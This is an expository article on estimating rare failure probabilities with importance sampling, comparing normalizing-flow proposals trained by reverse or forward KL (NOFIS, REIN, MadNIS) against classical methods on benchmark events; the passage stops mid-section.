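# Normalizing flows and variational objectives as learned proposals for rare-event estimation

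## Estimating a rare failure probability with a learned proposal

Rare-event estimation is the task of computing a very small probability that a system fails, when the only way to learn whether an input causes failure is to run a simulation. The problem comes up in circuit design, structural engineering, aviation and automated driving. The probabilities typically lie between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹ or lower, according to *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026). At such values, direct simulation produces almost no failures.

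Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, that produces failures often, and then weights each result to correct for the change. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to the early 1950s. A badly chosen proposal can make the estimate worse than one from plain simulation. Practitioners have long chosen proposals from simple families such as Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians. Since 2023, several groups have instead trained normalizing flows, which are neural networks that represent a probability distribution, as proposals.

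### The failure probability and the cost of plain simulation

Write x for the vector of uncertain inputs (manufacturing tolerances, say, or wind loads) and p(x) for its density, the nominal distribution. A simulator takes x and returns a score g(x), the failure function, and the system fails when g(x) is zero or less. The failure probability is

P = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] p(x) dx,

where 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The density p is easy to evaluate and to sample, and is often a standard Gaussian. The function g is a black box, and one evaluation may mean an expensive computer simulation. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*, therefore state the goal as an accurate estimate of P with as few calls to g as possible. Calls made while training a proposal count towards that total as much as the calls behind the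 final estimate.

Plain Monte Carlo draws N inputs from p, runs the simulator on each and reports the fraction that fail. Each draw is a coin toss with success probability P, so the estimate has mean P and variance P(1 − P)/N. Absolute error means little here: an error of 10⁻⁵ is excellent for a probability of one half and useless for a probability of 10⁻⁶. The usual yardstick is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean:

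CoV = √((1 − P) / (N P)) ≈ 1/√(N P).

N P is the expected number of failures among the draws. A coefficient of variation of 10% requires about 100 failures, so it takes about 100/P simulator calls.

A two-dimensional test event from Gao and colleagues makes the numbers concrete. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normals, and the system fails inside either of two disks of radius 1, centred at (3.8, 3.8) and (−3.8, −3.8):

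g(x) = min{(x₁ − 3.8)² + (x₂ − 3.8)², (x₁ + 3.8)² + (x₂ + 3.8)²} − 1.

Each disk is a failure region, meaning a connected part of input space in which the system fails. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) gives the total failure probability as 4.79 × 10⁻⁶; Gao and colleagues used a reference value about 1% lower. By symmetry, each disk contributes half. The nearest point of either disk lies 4.37 units from the origin, and the normal density falls so steeply at that distance that failures concentrate near the inner edge. In the upper disk, their average position is about (3.3, 3.3), well short of the centre. The failures form two thin leaf shapes on a plot, and the test is called "Leaf".

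Estimating this event's probability with a 10% coefficient of variation takes about 2.1 × 10⁷ plain draws, or eight months of computing at one second per draw. A run of 100,000 draws contains 0.48 failures on average. When Lorek and colleagues made 20 such runs, 16 contained no failures and so gave an estimate of zero.

### Importance sampling and the ideal proposal

For any density q, one can multiply and divide the integrand by q(x):

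P = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, which suggests the estimator

P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) ≤ 0] p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q.

Here q is the proposal and p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. If q produces a failing input a thousand times as often as p would, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimator is unbiased as long as q is positive wherever a failure has positive nominal density. Gao and colleagues require q to be positive wherever p is, which is stricter than necessary because inputs that do not fail contribute zero whatever their weight. A proposal confined to the upper disk would violate even the weaker condition for the two-disk event. It would estimate 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, and more draws would only tighten the estimate around that wrong number.

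The best choice of q follows from the same formula. Take the nominal density, cut it down to the failures and rescale it to integrate to one:

q*(x) = 1[g(x) ≤ 0] p(x) / P.

Every draw from this ideal proposal is a failure and has weight p(x)/q*(x) = P, so a single simulation would give the exact answer with zero variance. But the formula for q* contains P, the quantity being estimated, and the failure set, which is unknown before running the simulator. In practice, one chooses a family of densities that can be sampled and searches for the member closest to q*.

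"Closest" has an exact meaning for this purpose. The contribution of one draw is w(x) = 1[g(x) ≤ 0] p(x)/q(x), which equals P q*(x)/q(x), and its mean under q is P. Dividing its variance by P² gives

Var(w)/P² = ∫ q*(x)²/q(x) dx − 1 = ∫ (q*(x) − q(x))²/q(x) dx.

The last expression is the chi-square divergence of q* from q, written χ²(q*‖q). The relative variance of one draw therefore equals this divergence, and the average of N independent draws has a CoV of √(χ²/N). Agapiou and colleagues base their theory of how many samples importance sampling needs on the same quantity, in the form χ² + 1, which is the second moment of the normalized weights.

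Plain Monte Carlo is the special case q = p, where the chi-square divergence χ² is 1/P − 1, or about 209,000 for the two-disk event. Reaching a 10% coefficient of variation takes 100χ² draws, so a proposal with χ² = 5 would need 500.

Because q is in the denominator, too little density on part of the failure set increases χ² far more than too much density elsewhere. A proposal that sends half its draws to places where nothing fails and distributes the other half exactly like q* has a χ² of only 1. A proposal whose draws all land in the disks, with the right distribution within each disk but only one draw in a thousand going to the lower one, has a χ² of about 249. For some proposals the integral diverges and the variance is infinite.

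Practitioners often report the same information as an effective sample size (ESS), roughly the number of independent draws from q* that N weighted draws are worth. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives it in the form

ESS = N / (1 + χ²(q*‖q)),

and the usual estimate from the sample itself is (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². For plain Monte Carlo the formula reduces to N P, the expected number of failures. The weights in it must include the failure indicator. The bare ratio p(x)/q(x) measures how well q imitates the nominal distribution, which is the last thing a good proposal should do. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) adds a caution: the effective sample size does not settle how accurate importance sampling will be for any particular quantity. The CoV formula above covers the failure probability, but someone who also wants the average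 repair cost among failures could do better or worse than the ESS suggests.

### How a normalizing flow works

A proposal has to supply samples, and it has to supply the value of q(x) at each of them, since the weight depends on it. A normalizing flow does both exactly. The construction rests on a change of variables, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain in terms of volume. Draw a random vector u from a simple base density b(u), usually a standard normal, and pass it through an invertible, differentiable function T to get x = T(u). The probability in a small patch around u moves to the image of that patch around x. If T stretches the patch to twice its volume, the density there halves. The Jacobian matrix J(u), the table of all partial derivatives of T, measures the stretching through its determinant,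 and so

q(x) = b(u) / |det J(u)|, where u = T⁻¹(x).

Sampling uses T, and density evaluation uses its inverse. Computing the Jacobian determinant of an arbitrary function of D variables takes on the order of D³ operations, so the practical problem is to build flexible functions that are easy to invert and have determinants that are fast to compute.

The affine coupling layer of Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, is the standard answer, and several of the flow methods for rare events use it. Split the input z into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The layer outputs

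y₁ = z₁,
y₂ = z₂ · exp(s(z₁)) + t(z₁),

where s and t are neural networks. The first part passes through unchanged. The layer stretches and shifts the second part by amounts that depend on the first.

With one coordinate in each part, the Jacobian has first row (1, 0) and second row (∂y₂/∂z₁, exp(s(z₁))). The zero in the corner makes the matrix triangular, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, here exp(s(z₁)). With longer vectors it is the exponential of the sum of the entries of s(z₁). The awkward entry ∂y₂/∂z₁, which contains the derivatives of both networks, drops out. The inverse is just as simple:

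z₁ = y₁,
z₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁)).

Nothing here requires inverting s or t, so both networks can be as complicated as the designer likes.

One layer leaves half of the vector untouched. Dinh and colleagues therefore stack layers in an alternating pattern, so that the part one layer leaves alone is the part the next one changes. Determinants of successive layers multiply, which makes the log-density a running sum:

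log q(x) = log b(u) − Σₖ log |det Jₖ|.

Two layers are enough to turn a round Gaussian cloud into something like the two leaves. The first layer scales the second coordinate by 0.3 and adds a shift that rises steeply from −3.3 to 3.3 as the first coordinate passes through zero, so the right half of the cloud moves up and the left half moves down. The second layer shrinks the first coordinate and shifts it by about 3, to the right where the second coordinate is positive and to the left where it is negative. The cloud now has two clumps, near (3.3, 3.3) and (−3.3, −3.3).

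The flow still places a little probability between the clumps, because a continuous map cannot split a connected distribution into separate pieces. More generally, coupling layers map the whole space onto itself, so a flow with a normal base has positive density at every point. The support condition of importance sampling therefore always holds in theory, even when the density in some failure region is so small that no draw would land there in a sample of realistic size.

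Papamakarios and colleagues show that flows can represent any distribution that has positive density everywhere and reasonably smooth conditional distributions. The ideal proposal has zero density outside the failure set, so a flow can approach it but never equal it. They also warn that results about what flows can represent don't guarantee how flows will behave in practice.

Exact densities matter more in importance sampling than in most uses of generative models, such as image generation, because any error in the proposal density q carries over to the estimate. If a model reported a density 20% too low throughout a failure region, the estimate would overstate the probability of that region by 25%, and more draws would not correct it. *A Flow-Based Generative Model for Rare-Event Simulation* (Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese, 2023) describes an earlier framework in which one network produced the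 samples and a second approximated their density. The second network complicated training and made it hard to go beyond low-dimensional problems. The paper's flow computes the density exactly, so it doesn't need a second network. Evaluating q also requires no simulator calls, so computing the exact weights takes little time compared with the rest of the estimation.

### Forward and reverse KL

Training requires a loss that can be estimated from samples. Most methods use a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio of two densities, because KL objectives lead directly to Monte Carlo estimates, as Lorek and colleagues explain. The divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions require different samples.

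The forward KL averages over the failures:

KL(q*‖q) = average over x from q* of [log q*(x) − log q(x)].

The first term does not depend on q, so minimizing the forward KL means maximizing the average of log q(x) over failures, which is maximum-likelihood fitting with failures as the data. This requires samples from q* but not its density. Since failure samples are missing at the start, practitioners draw from another proposal r and weight each failing draw by p(x)/r(x). Forward KL heavily penalizes a proposal that leaves out part of the target, because −log q(x) is large wherever failures occur and q is close to zero.

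The reverse KL averages over the proposal's own draws:

KL(q‖q*) = average over x from q of [log q(x) − log q*(x)].

Training requires no failure examples, because the flow generates its own inputs. It also requires the density of q* only up to a constant, so P can be unknown. However, this direction of the KL divergence barely penalizes a proposal for missing a failure region, because the average is over the flow's own samples and almost none of them fall there.

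The hard edge of q* also causes a problem for the reverse direction, as Gao and colleagues explain. If a single training draw falls outside the failure set, log q*(x) is minus infinity and the loss is undefined. If every draw falls inside, q* and p differ only by a constant factor at those draws, so training pulls the proposal back towards the nominal distribution. Gao and colleagues instead train on a tempered target that leaves some density on inputs that do not fail. It is proportional to p(x) inside the failure set and to p(x) exp(−τ g(x)) outside it, where the constant τ sets how fast the density decays. Lorek and colleagues get a similar effect by replacing the indicator with a smooth S-shaped function of g. The usual way of training a flow by reverse KL also requires derivatives of g, because it differentiates the target along the draws. Lorek and colleagues describe a noisier gradient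 estimate that does not need them.

The error of the final estimate depends on the chi-square divergence, not on either KL divergence. *Context-aware surrogate modeling* shows that exp(KL(q*‖q)) is at most 1 + χ²(q*‖q). A forward KL of 5 therefore implies a chi-square divergence, and so a relative variance per draw, of at least 147. The inequality gives no upper bound on the variance, so a small forward KL does not ensure a small variance.

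### The classical cross-entropy method

Forward KL was used for rare events long before flows, as the objective of the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein formalized in 1999. The method handles the cold start, where the first proposal yields almost no failures to fit, by working through a series of easier events. The steps below follow the version that Lorek and colleagues use as a baseline, with signs changed so that failure means g(x) ≤ 0.

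1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal (in the first round, typically the nominal distribution) and run the simulator on each.
2. Set a threshold a such that a fixed share of the batch, for example 20%, scores at or below a. If this gives a value below zero, use zero.
3. Keep the draws with g(x) ≤ a and give each the weight p(x)/q(x), where q is the current proposal.
4. Fit the new proposal by maximizing the weighted sum of log q(x) over the draws kept. For a Gaussian this amounts to computing their weighted mean and covariance.
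5. Blend the new parameters with the old ones to damp the noise, and return to the first step unless a has reached zero.

The threshold falls from round to round because a low score means failure here; in papers where a high score means failure, it rises. In the two-disk example, the set where g(x) ≤ 26 consists of two disks of radius 5.2, and a standard normal draw lands in one of them more than half the time. The radius is 3 at a threshold of 8 and 1 at a threshold of zero. Each round only has to reach a slightly smaller target than the last. Because of the weights, the target of every fit is the nominal distribution restricted to the current event, regardless of which regions the previous proposal favoured.

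The family of densities limits what these rounds can achieve. Lorek and colleagues prove that the single Gaussian with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and covariance as the failures. For the two disks, that mean is the origin, halfway between them and more than four units from the nearest failure. Numerical integration over the disks gives a standard deviation of 4.7 along the diagonal that joins them and 0.37 across it. The fitted Gaussian is long and thin and peaks where nothing fails, and only about one draw in six lands in a disk. No single Gaussian can match the target's two-peaked shape much better, because a Gaussian has only one peak.

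A proposal that fits poorly can still be useful. The same integration gives a chi-square divergence of about 22, so roughly 2,200 draws reach a 10% CoV, nearly ten thousand times fewer than plain Monte Carlo needs. The two-disk event is a relatively easy case because both disks lie on one line through the origin, so a thin ellipse can cover them. If there were four disks at the corners of a square, the ellipse would have to cover everything in between. A mixture with one Gaussian per disk avoids this problem, provided that it has enough components and the training draws reach every disk.

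### Where researchers disagree

Researchers differ on which of these weaknesses to repair first. Gibson and colleagues focus on the proposal family, arguing that the usual parametric models are often not flexible enough for interesting systems and that a flow is. Others focus on the training objective, but the evidence on which KL direction works better conflicts. Gao and colleagues found that forward KL did significantly worse than reverse KL when they trained their flow. In the Gaussian-mixture experiments of Lorek and colleagues, full forward-KL training cut the variance on the two-disk event almost five times as far as reverse-KL training did, yet it performed far worse on a linear event in 100 dimensions. Lorek and colleagues argue for first spreading the proposal over the failure regions by whatever means work, and only then fitting it with either divergence. A fourth approach is to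 learn a conservative failure set, large enough to contain the true failures with high confidence, and build the proposal on that, accepting some overestimation of P to avoid missing a region. These approaches overlap in practice. Lorek and colleagues offer a flow as an optional last stage, while Helal and Elvira train a mixture of flows on both KL directions at once and draw part of each training batch from a broad distribution, in case the mixture has not yet reached some failure region.

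## The case for flows trained on their own samples

A rare-event study usually starts with no examples of failure, and finding some takes most of the effort. A flow trained by reverse KL doesn't need any, because its loss is computed from the flow's own samples using two functions the engineer already has, the nominal density and the failure function. Gibson and colleagues have a second reason for wanting such a flow. They argue that standard methods often find proposals good enough to estimate a probability, but that an analyst who wants to see how failures come about needs a very close copy of the ideal proposal. Getting one has usually required choosing a distribution family to suit the problem, and they want a method that works without prior knowledge of which family to choose.

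### The loss and its minimum

Let h(x) be a function proportional to the density that the flow should match, and let c be its integral, which can stay unknown. Gibson and colleagues draw u from the base density b, compute x = T(u) and minimize

L = average over u from b of [log b(u) − log |det J(u)| − log h(x)].

By the change-of-variables formula, the first two terms add up to log q(x). The loss is therefore the average of log q(x) − log h(x) over the flow's own draws. Writing h as c times the normalized density h/c gives

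L = KL(q‖h/c) − log c.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two densities agree. The minimum of L is therefore −log c, and L exceeds this minimum by the remaining divergence. The constant −log c does not affect the gradient.

For a failure probability, Gibson and colleagues take h(x) = p(x) exp(−α max(g(x), 0)). The exponential is a penalty factor, equal to 1 for failures and shrinking as the score rises above zero; they set α to 100. With this choice the loss splits into two parts:

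L = KL(q‖p) + α × average over x from q of max(g(x), 0).

The reverse-KL loss has two terms. The first grows as the flow moves away from the nominal distribution, and the second grows as the flow's samples get farther from failure. Because some samples come closer to failure than others, even a batch with no failures gives a usable gradient, so training can start from cold, before any failures have been found.

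The same formula shows why the penalty has to be soft. A hard indicator corresponds to an infinite α, so a single non-failing draw makes the loss infinite. If every draw in a batch fails, only KL(q‖p) remains, which pulls the flow back toward the nominal distribution. Even a flow with 99% of its draws in the failure set would have an infinite loss on about 98% of batches of 400. Gao and colleagues add that the hard target jumps at the failure boundary, while the softened one is continuous.

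Softening the target wastes few draws. Gibson and colleagues test their method on the event that a standard normal variable exceeds 3, which has probability 0.00135. With α = 100, the softened target keeps about 3% of its mass just below 3, so a perfectly trained flow would waste about 3% of its draws. The final estimate uses the true indicator and stays unbiased. With 1,000 draws from the trained flow, the estimate was 0.001346, and the relative variance per draw was about 0.04. At that variance, 376 draws are enough for a coefficient of variation of 1%, while plain Monte Carlo needs 7.4 million.

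The minimum of the loss depends on c, which is close to P, so it is unknown until P is known. On the two-disk event, the loss of a flow confined to one disk would level off near 12.9 instead of 12.2, and the loss curve alone would not show that the flow had missed the other disk.

### A flexible layer, an option and two slits

Training of this kind only ever runs the flow forwards, from u to x. Fitting a flow to data also requires the inverse, because each data point has to go back to the base distribution. Gibson and colleagues use the extra freedom to replace the affine coupling layer with a more flexible one, which they base on a function from earlier work by Ziegler and Rush:

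r(z) = θ₁z + θ₂ + θ₃ / (1 + (θ₄z + θ₅)²).

The function r is a straight line plus a bump. The bump has height θ₃ and is centered where θ₄z + θ₅ is zero, and a larger θ₄ makes it narrower. An affine layer stretches every value of a coordinate by the same factor once the other half of the vector is fixed. The bump changes the slope locally, so the layer can lower the density on one side of a point and raise it on the other. To be invertible, r has to rise everywhere. The steepest slope of the bump is 9θ₄|θ₃|/(8√3), and the line's slope θ₁ must exceed it, which gives the condition |θ₃| < 8√3 θ₁/(9θ₄). A neural network reads the other half of the vector and outputs five parameters that always satisfy the condition with a 5% margin. Inverting r would require solving a cubic equation, but the method never needs the inverse.

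Their most practical example is an Asian call option, whose payoff depends on the average price of a stock over four months. The stock's path consists of 88 random increments, and the rare event is a discounted payoff of at least 14. From 10,000 plain draws they estimated a probability of 0.0022 with a relative error of 21%. From 10,000 draws of the flow they got 0.00158 with a relative error of 0.46%, a variance about 2,100 times smaller. In the simulated paths that produce such payoffs, most of the price growth comes within the first three months instead of continuing steadily to the end.

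In both examples, training took more evaluations than the method saved. Training for the option took 100,000 iterations, or 100 million evaluations at the batch size of 1,000 that the paper gives for pricing the same option. Plain Monte Carlo would have reached the 0.46% error with about 30 million. The one-dimensional example took 30 million training evaluations to save 7.4 million. The extra evaluations hardly matter for a payoff formula that a computer evaluates in microseconds, and seeing how the event happens may justify them. But they rule out this form of the method for a simulator that takes a minute per run.

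The other example bears more directly on unknown failure regions. A particle takes random steps in a plane and has to pass through one of two slits in a barrier and then reach a screen ten units away. Its total horizontal movement is a standard normal variable, so the probability of success is below 2 × 10⁻²³. Gibson and colleagues trained flows with 100, 500 and 1,000 input dimensions, and between 90.3% and 91.6% of the paths from each flow met the condition. This is impressive evidence that a flow can match a complicated distribution in 1,000 dimensions, but much weaker evidence that a flow can find failures, because the researchers set the base distribution by hand. They used a mixture of two Gaussians, one for paths heading up and to the right and one for paths heading down and to the right, so the flow began with the right number of regions and roughly the right directions. In the 100-dimensional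 version, the average path of either component ends 50 units to the right, far beyond the screen.

### Training in stages

Gao and colleagues think a flow should not be trained directly on a rare event, because almost no draws land inside it. Their method, normalizing flow assisted importance sampling (NOFIS), works through a series of easier events and trains one block of the flow for each (Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *NOFIS*). The cross-entropy method also uses a series of easier events, but Gao and colleagues took the idea from an older technique called subset simulation.

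The user picks thresholds a₁ > a₂ > … > a_M = 0, which define nested events g(x) ≤ a_m. The target for stage m is proportional to

p(x) · exp(min(τ(a_m − g(x)), 0)).

Setting a_m to zero gives the tempered target of the previous section. With the temperature τ at its usual value of 10, an input that misses the threshold by 0.1 keeps 37% of its nominal density, and one that misses by 1 keeps less than 0.005%.

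In the first stage, NOFIS trains eight coupling layers to transform the nominal distribution into the first target. It then freezes those layers, appends eight new ones, and trains the new ones. The new layers start close to the identity function, so the first draws of the second stage follow almost the same distribution that the first stage learned. If the second event is only a little smaller than the first, many of these draws already lie inside it. NOFIS repeats this process until the threshold reaches zero, then uses the full stack of layers as the proposal.

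Each of the M stages runs for E epochs, with a fresh batch of N draws per epoch, and the final estimate takes N_IS more, so the total is M × E × N + N_IS simulator calls. On the two-disk event, Gao and colleagues used 4 stages, 20 epochs and batches of 400, for 32,000 training calls. The final estimate added only 20 (50 according to their appendix). Freezing saves computing time but not simulator calls, since every new draw still has to go through the simulator once.

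They tried two shortcuts, training all layers at once on the final target and minimizing the average of the M losses, but neither worked. Leaving the earlier layers free to keep training worked, but it took more computation and did not consistently improve accuracy. The failure of direct training seems to conflict with the results of Gibson and colleagues, who trained directly throughout. The training budget is one likely reason for the difference, since each slit flow took 20 million training evaluations. The option payoff, at 0.0016, was also not very rare.

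### Ten test events

Gao and colleagues compared NOFIS with six other methods:

- plain Monte Carlo;
- regression, which trains a neural network to imitate the simulator and then runs the network on a huge sample;
- a chain of classifiers, one per nested event, which decide which inputs are worth simulating;
- subset simulation, which moves through the same nested events with Markov chains and multiplies the conditional probabilities;
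- scaled-sigma sampling, which inflates the spread of the inputs until failures are common and extrapolates back;
- adaptive importance sampling with Gaussian mixtures and a cross-entropy loss.

Five of the events come from standard mathematical functions, and the others from an operational amplifier, a mechanical oscillator, a charge-pump circuit, a light-splitting photonic chip (the Y-branch) and an image classifier with noise in its weights (ResNet). Each entry below gives the number of simulator calls in thousands, then the average error in orders of magnitude. An error of 0.3 means the estimate is off by a factor of two.

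| Event (inputs) | P | Plain | Regression | Classifiers | Subset sim. | Scaled-sigma | Adaptive IS | NOFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, two disks (2) | 4.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 / 9.11 | 50 / 9.30 | 47.5 / 4.79 | 42 / 0.23 | 40 / 0.70 | 35 / 0.25 | 32 / 0.11 |
| Cube (6) | 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ | 500 / 11.33 | 500 / 10.62 | 279.9 / 7.28 | 206 / 0.096 | 400 / 1.53 | 227 / 6.23 | 197.5 / 0.078 |
| Rosenbrock (10) | 4.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 / 1.87 | 7 / 0.96 | 8.3 / 0.85 | 7 / 0.40 | 8 / 0.46 | 8.4 / 15.07 | 7 / 0.32 |
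| Levy (20) | 3.70 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 / 11.80 | 50 / 14.56 | 50 / 4.31 | 49 / 0.53 | failed | 56 / 9.20 | 48.2 / 0.44 |
| Powell (40) | 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 / 11.0 | 10 / 3.66 | 9.6 / 3.52 | 9 / 5.80 | 8 / 0.84 | 7.9 / 15.56 | 7 / 0.38 |
| Amplifier (5) | 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 / 5.4 | 50 / 3.63 | 49 / 3.58 | 45 / 0.08 | 60 / 0.85 | 48 / 2.89 | 45 / 0.07 |
| Oscillator (6) | 1.81 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 / 13.58 | 50 / 0.24 | 40.1 / 4.33 | 45 / 0.13 | 40 / 1.17 | 43 / 2.62 | 31 / 0.12 |
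| Charge pump (16) | 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 / 8.27 | 100 / 8.73 | 50.5 / 3.66 | 45 / 0.15 | 40 / 1.31 | 43 / 12.77 | 35 / 0.12 |
| Y-branch (26) | 4.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 / 2.52 | 50 / 4.18 | 23.9 / 2.84 | 35 / 0.18 | 40 / 0.30 | 43 / 15.28 | 32.5 / 0.11 |
| ResNet (62) | 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 / 4.16 | 20 / 8.13 | 22.9 / 3.62 | 20 / 0.55 | 20 / 3.12 | failed | 18 / 0.61 |

NOFIS has the lowest error in nine of the ten rows, usually with the fewest calls. The very large errors in the other columns are partly due to Gao and colleagues counting an estimate of zero as 10⁻²⁰. Under this rule, a run on the two-disk event that finds no failures has an error of almost 15, so the 9.11 for plain Monte Carlo mostly reflects how many of the 20 runs found none.

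Subset simulation is the strongest competitor, and the flow often beats it only narrowly, with average errors of 0.07 against 0.08 for the amplifier and 0.12 against 0.13 for the oscillator. The table doesn't report the spread behind these averages. The reference probabilities are also uncertain, because all but one come from plain Monte Carlo with 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ draws. With 10⁸ draws, the oscillator's reference value would rest on about 180 failures and could easily be off by 0.03. The flow's clear win over subset simulation is on the 40-dimensional Powell function, where subset simulation broke down. On ResNet, subset simulation did slightly better, though there were only four runs.

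The adaptive importance sampling column is somewhat suspect. An average error of 0.11 on the two-disk event corresponds to a coefficient of variation of roughly 30%, which with 20 to 50 final draws implies a chi-square divergence of about 2 to 5. That indicates a good proposal; the single Gaussian with the lowest forward KL has a divergence of about 22. But a sampler that found this Gaussian and kept 10,000 of its 35,000 calls for the final estimate would have had an error of about 0.02. The baseline, which could use several Gaussians, had an error of 0.25. Its proposal was evidently far from the best in its own family, so its results are weak evidence of what well-trained Gaussian proposals can do.

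### The forward-KL comparison

Gao and colleagues also tried their method with forward KL divergence instead of reverse, and the flow did not train properly. They attribute this to how they estimated the loss. Forward KL is an average over the target, which they could not sample, so they drew samples from the flow and reweighted them. The resulting estimate is the batch average of r log r, where r(x) is the ratio of target density to flow density.

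A perfect fit has r = 1 everywhere and a loss of zero, but r log r also goes to zero as r does. A flow that moves all its draws to places where the target has almost no density therefore also gets a loss close to zero. The minimum of r log r is −0.37, at r = 0.37, so a batch can even have a lower loss than a perfect fit. The true average includes rare draws with enormous r that offset these low values, but a finite batch almost never contains them.

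This is a sound reason to avoid that particular estimator, but weak evidence against forward KL in general. The cross-entropy method draws samples from an earlier proposal, holds them fixed, and maximizes the weighted log-density of the failures among them. A flow that gave those failures very low density would score very badly on that objective. Gao and colleagues report the result in words, without error figures, and did not test the cross-entropy objective with a flow.

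### REIN

Agnimitra Dasgupta and Erik Johnson developed a third method of this kind, *REIN* (reliability estimation via importance sampling with normalizing flows). It trains a flow to transform the input distribution into a proposal by minimizing the reverse KL to a modified version of the ideal proposal. As in NOFIS, this target is updated in sequence during training, so the flow is not trained on the final event from the start. Dasgupta and Johnson tested REIN on benchmarks with very low failure rates, several failure regions and many inputs, and applied it to a 34-storey building and a cantilever tube. A related 2023 conference paper of theirs, *Learning Importance Sampling Distributions via Normalizing Flows to Estimate Rare-Event Failure Probabilities*, compares the approach with subset simulation and the cross-entropy method and concludes that it can handle probabilities around 10⁻⁷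 with multiple failure regions. Two groups working on different kinds of engineering problem thus arrived at reverse KL with a changing target, which gives the idea some support beyond the results in the NOFIS table.

### Choosing the thresholds and the temperature

NOFIS requires the user to choose thresholds in advance, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. Their rule of thumb is to use about x stages for a probability near 10⁻ˣ, with each event about ten times rarer than the one before. Following it requires a rough idea of the probability and of how quickly failures become rarer as the threshold falls. A poor choice either wastes calls on extra stages or leaves a step too large for the new layers to learn.

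NOFIS could probably choose its thresholds from its samples, as Lorek and colleagues do. In each round of their initial search, the next threshold is a fixed quantile of the scores in the current batch, and the search stops once that quantile reaches the failure level, so users don't have to set the number of rounds in advance. The same rule should require no extra simulator calls in NOFIS, because the first batch of each stage comes almost exactly from the previous stage's proposal. The later flow mixture of Helal and Elvira still takes its tempering schedules as inputs.

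Temperature is a subtler problem, because a value that is too low puts the target in the wrong place. On the two-disk event, the nominal density rises steeply towards the origin, and the penalty has to fall faster than the density rises, which requires τ above about 2.2. At τ = 1 the target peaks 3.6 units from the origin, well short of the nearest failure at 4.37, so a flow that matched it perfectly would mostly produce non-failures. The right value also depends on the units of g. Switching the score from volts to millivolts would require dividing τ by a thousand. A very high τ brings back the problems of the hard indicator.

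The safe range for τ seems wide in practice. Gao and colleagues varied τ on the amplifier, the charge pump and the Y-branch and found that NOFIS performed well anywhere between 10 and 200. The best setting for each reduced the errors to 0.026, 0.054 and 0.023, less than half of those in the table. But a user could not count on that gain, because picking the setting with the smallest error requires knowing the true probability, and each setting tried needs another full training run.

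Lorek and colleagues replace the indicator with a sigmoid, which in the present notation is 1/(1 + exp(g(x)/w)). During training, they set the width w to a constant times the standard deviation of the scores, so a change of units cancels out in g(x)/w. Far from failure, the sigmoid decays like exp(−g(x)/w), so w plays the role of 1/τ. At the failure boundary it equals one half, whereas the NOFIS factor is still 1.

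### Simulators without derivatives

The more serious objection is that the usual way to compute the gradient, reparameterization, requires derivatives of g. It writes each draw as x = T(u) and differentiates through x with u held fixed, so the penalty term contributes the derivative of g with respect to every input. Gao and colleagues describe g as a computationally demanding black-box simulation, yet their algorithm backpropagates through a loss that contains it, and the formula MEN + N_IS does not count the derivatives.

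How much the need for gradients matters depends on the simulator. If g is an explicit formula or a smooth neural network, automatic differentiation computes the gradient with little extra work. Some physics codes have an adjoint solver, which computes all the derivatives with roughly as much work as one more simulation. If the simulator is closed, the only option is finite differences, which take one extra call per input for each gradient. The Y-branch has 26 inputs and NOFIS spent 22,500 training calls on it, so finite differences would raise the total to about 600,000 calls. Subset simulation used 35,000 calls and needs no derivatives, so NOFIS would lose its advantage in that row of the table if the simulator were a black box.

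There is a way to train by reverse KL from the values of g alone. *MadNIS* (2022), a method that also trains flows for importance sampling, derives the gradient in a form equivalent to

∇L = average over x from q of [(log q(x) − log h(x)) ∇log q(x)].

The gradient on the right is the gradient of the flow's own log-density, which is always available, so the simulator only has to supply a number for each draw. Training lowers the flow's density at draws where it is too high relative to the target and raises it at the others. *MadNIS* also adds a weight so that draws can come from a density other than the one being trained, such as an earlier state of the flow, which lets one batch of simulations be used for several training steps. Lorek and colleagues do the same in their reverse-KL fitting, with draws from the proposal produced by their initial search.

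Training without the derivative of g makes the gradient estimates noisier. The derivative gives the direction in which to move each draw. Without it, the direction has to be inferred by comparing the scores of many draws, which gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Lorek and colleagues note that gradient estimates of this type are unbiased but often have high variance. *Training normalizing flows with computationally intensive target probability distributions* (2023) offers a partial defence of the derivative-free estimator, whose variance is zero for a perfectly trained flow, while that of the reparameterized estimator need not be. At a perfect fit, log q(x) − log h(x) is the same for every draw, so subtracting the batch average gives zero each time.

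That helps late in training, but at a cold start the flow is far from its target and the noise is at its worst. Staged targets should narrow the gap because each new target is close to the current flow, but the published NOFIS experiments used backpropagation and do not test the combination. Helal and Elvira do train a staged flow mixture without derivatives of g, and they present it as suitable for black-box models. Their loss uses reverse KL to fit the proposal around failure regions already found, and adds a forward-KL term to discover the others.

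## The case for training on weighted failures

Reverse KL makes it possible to start training before anyone has seen a failure. Its weakness is that the penalty for leaving out a failure region has a low ceiling. Take the two-disk event and a proposal that matches q* exactly within each disk but sends too few draws to the lower one, whose correct share is one half:

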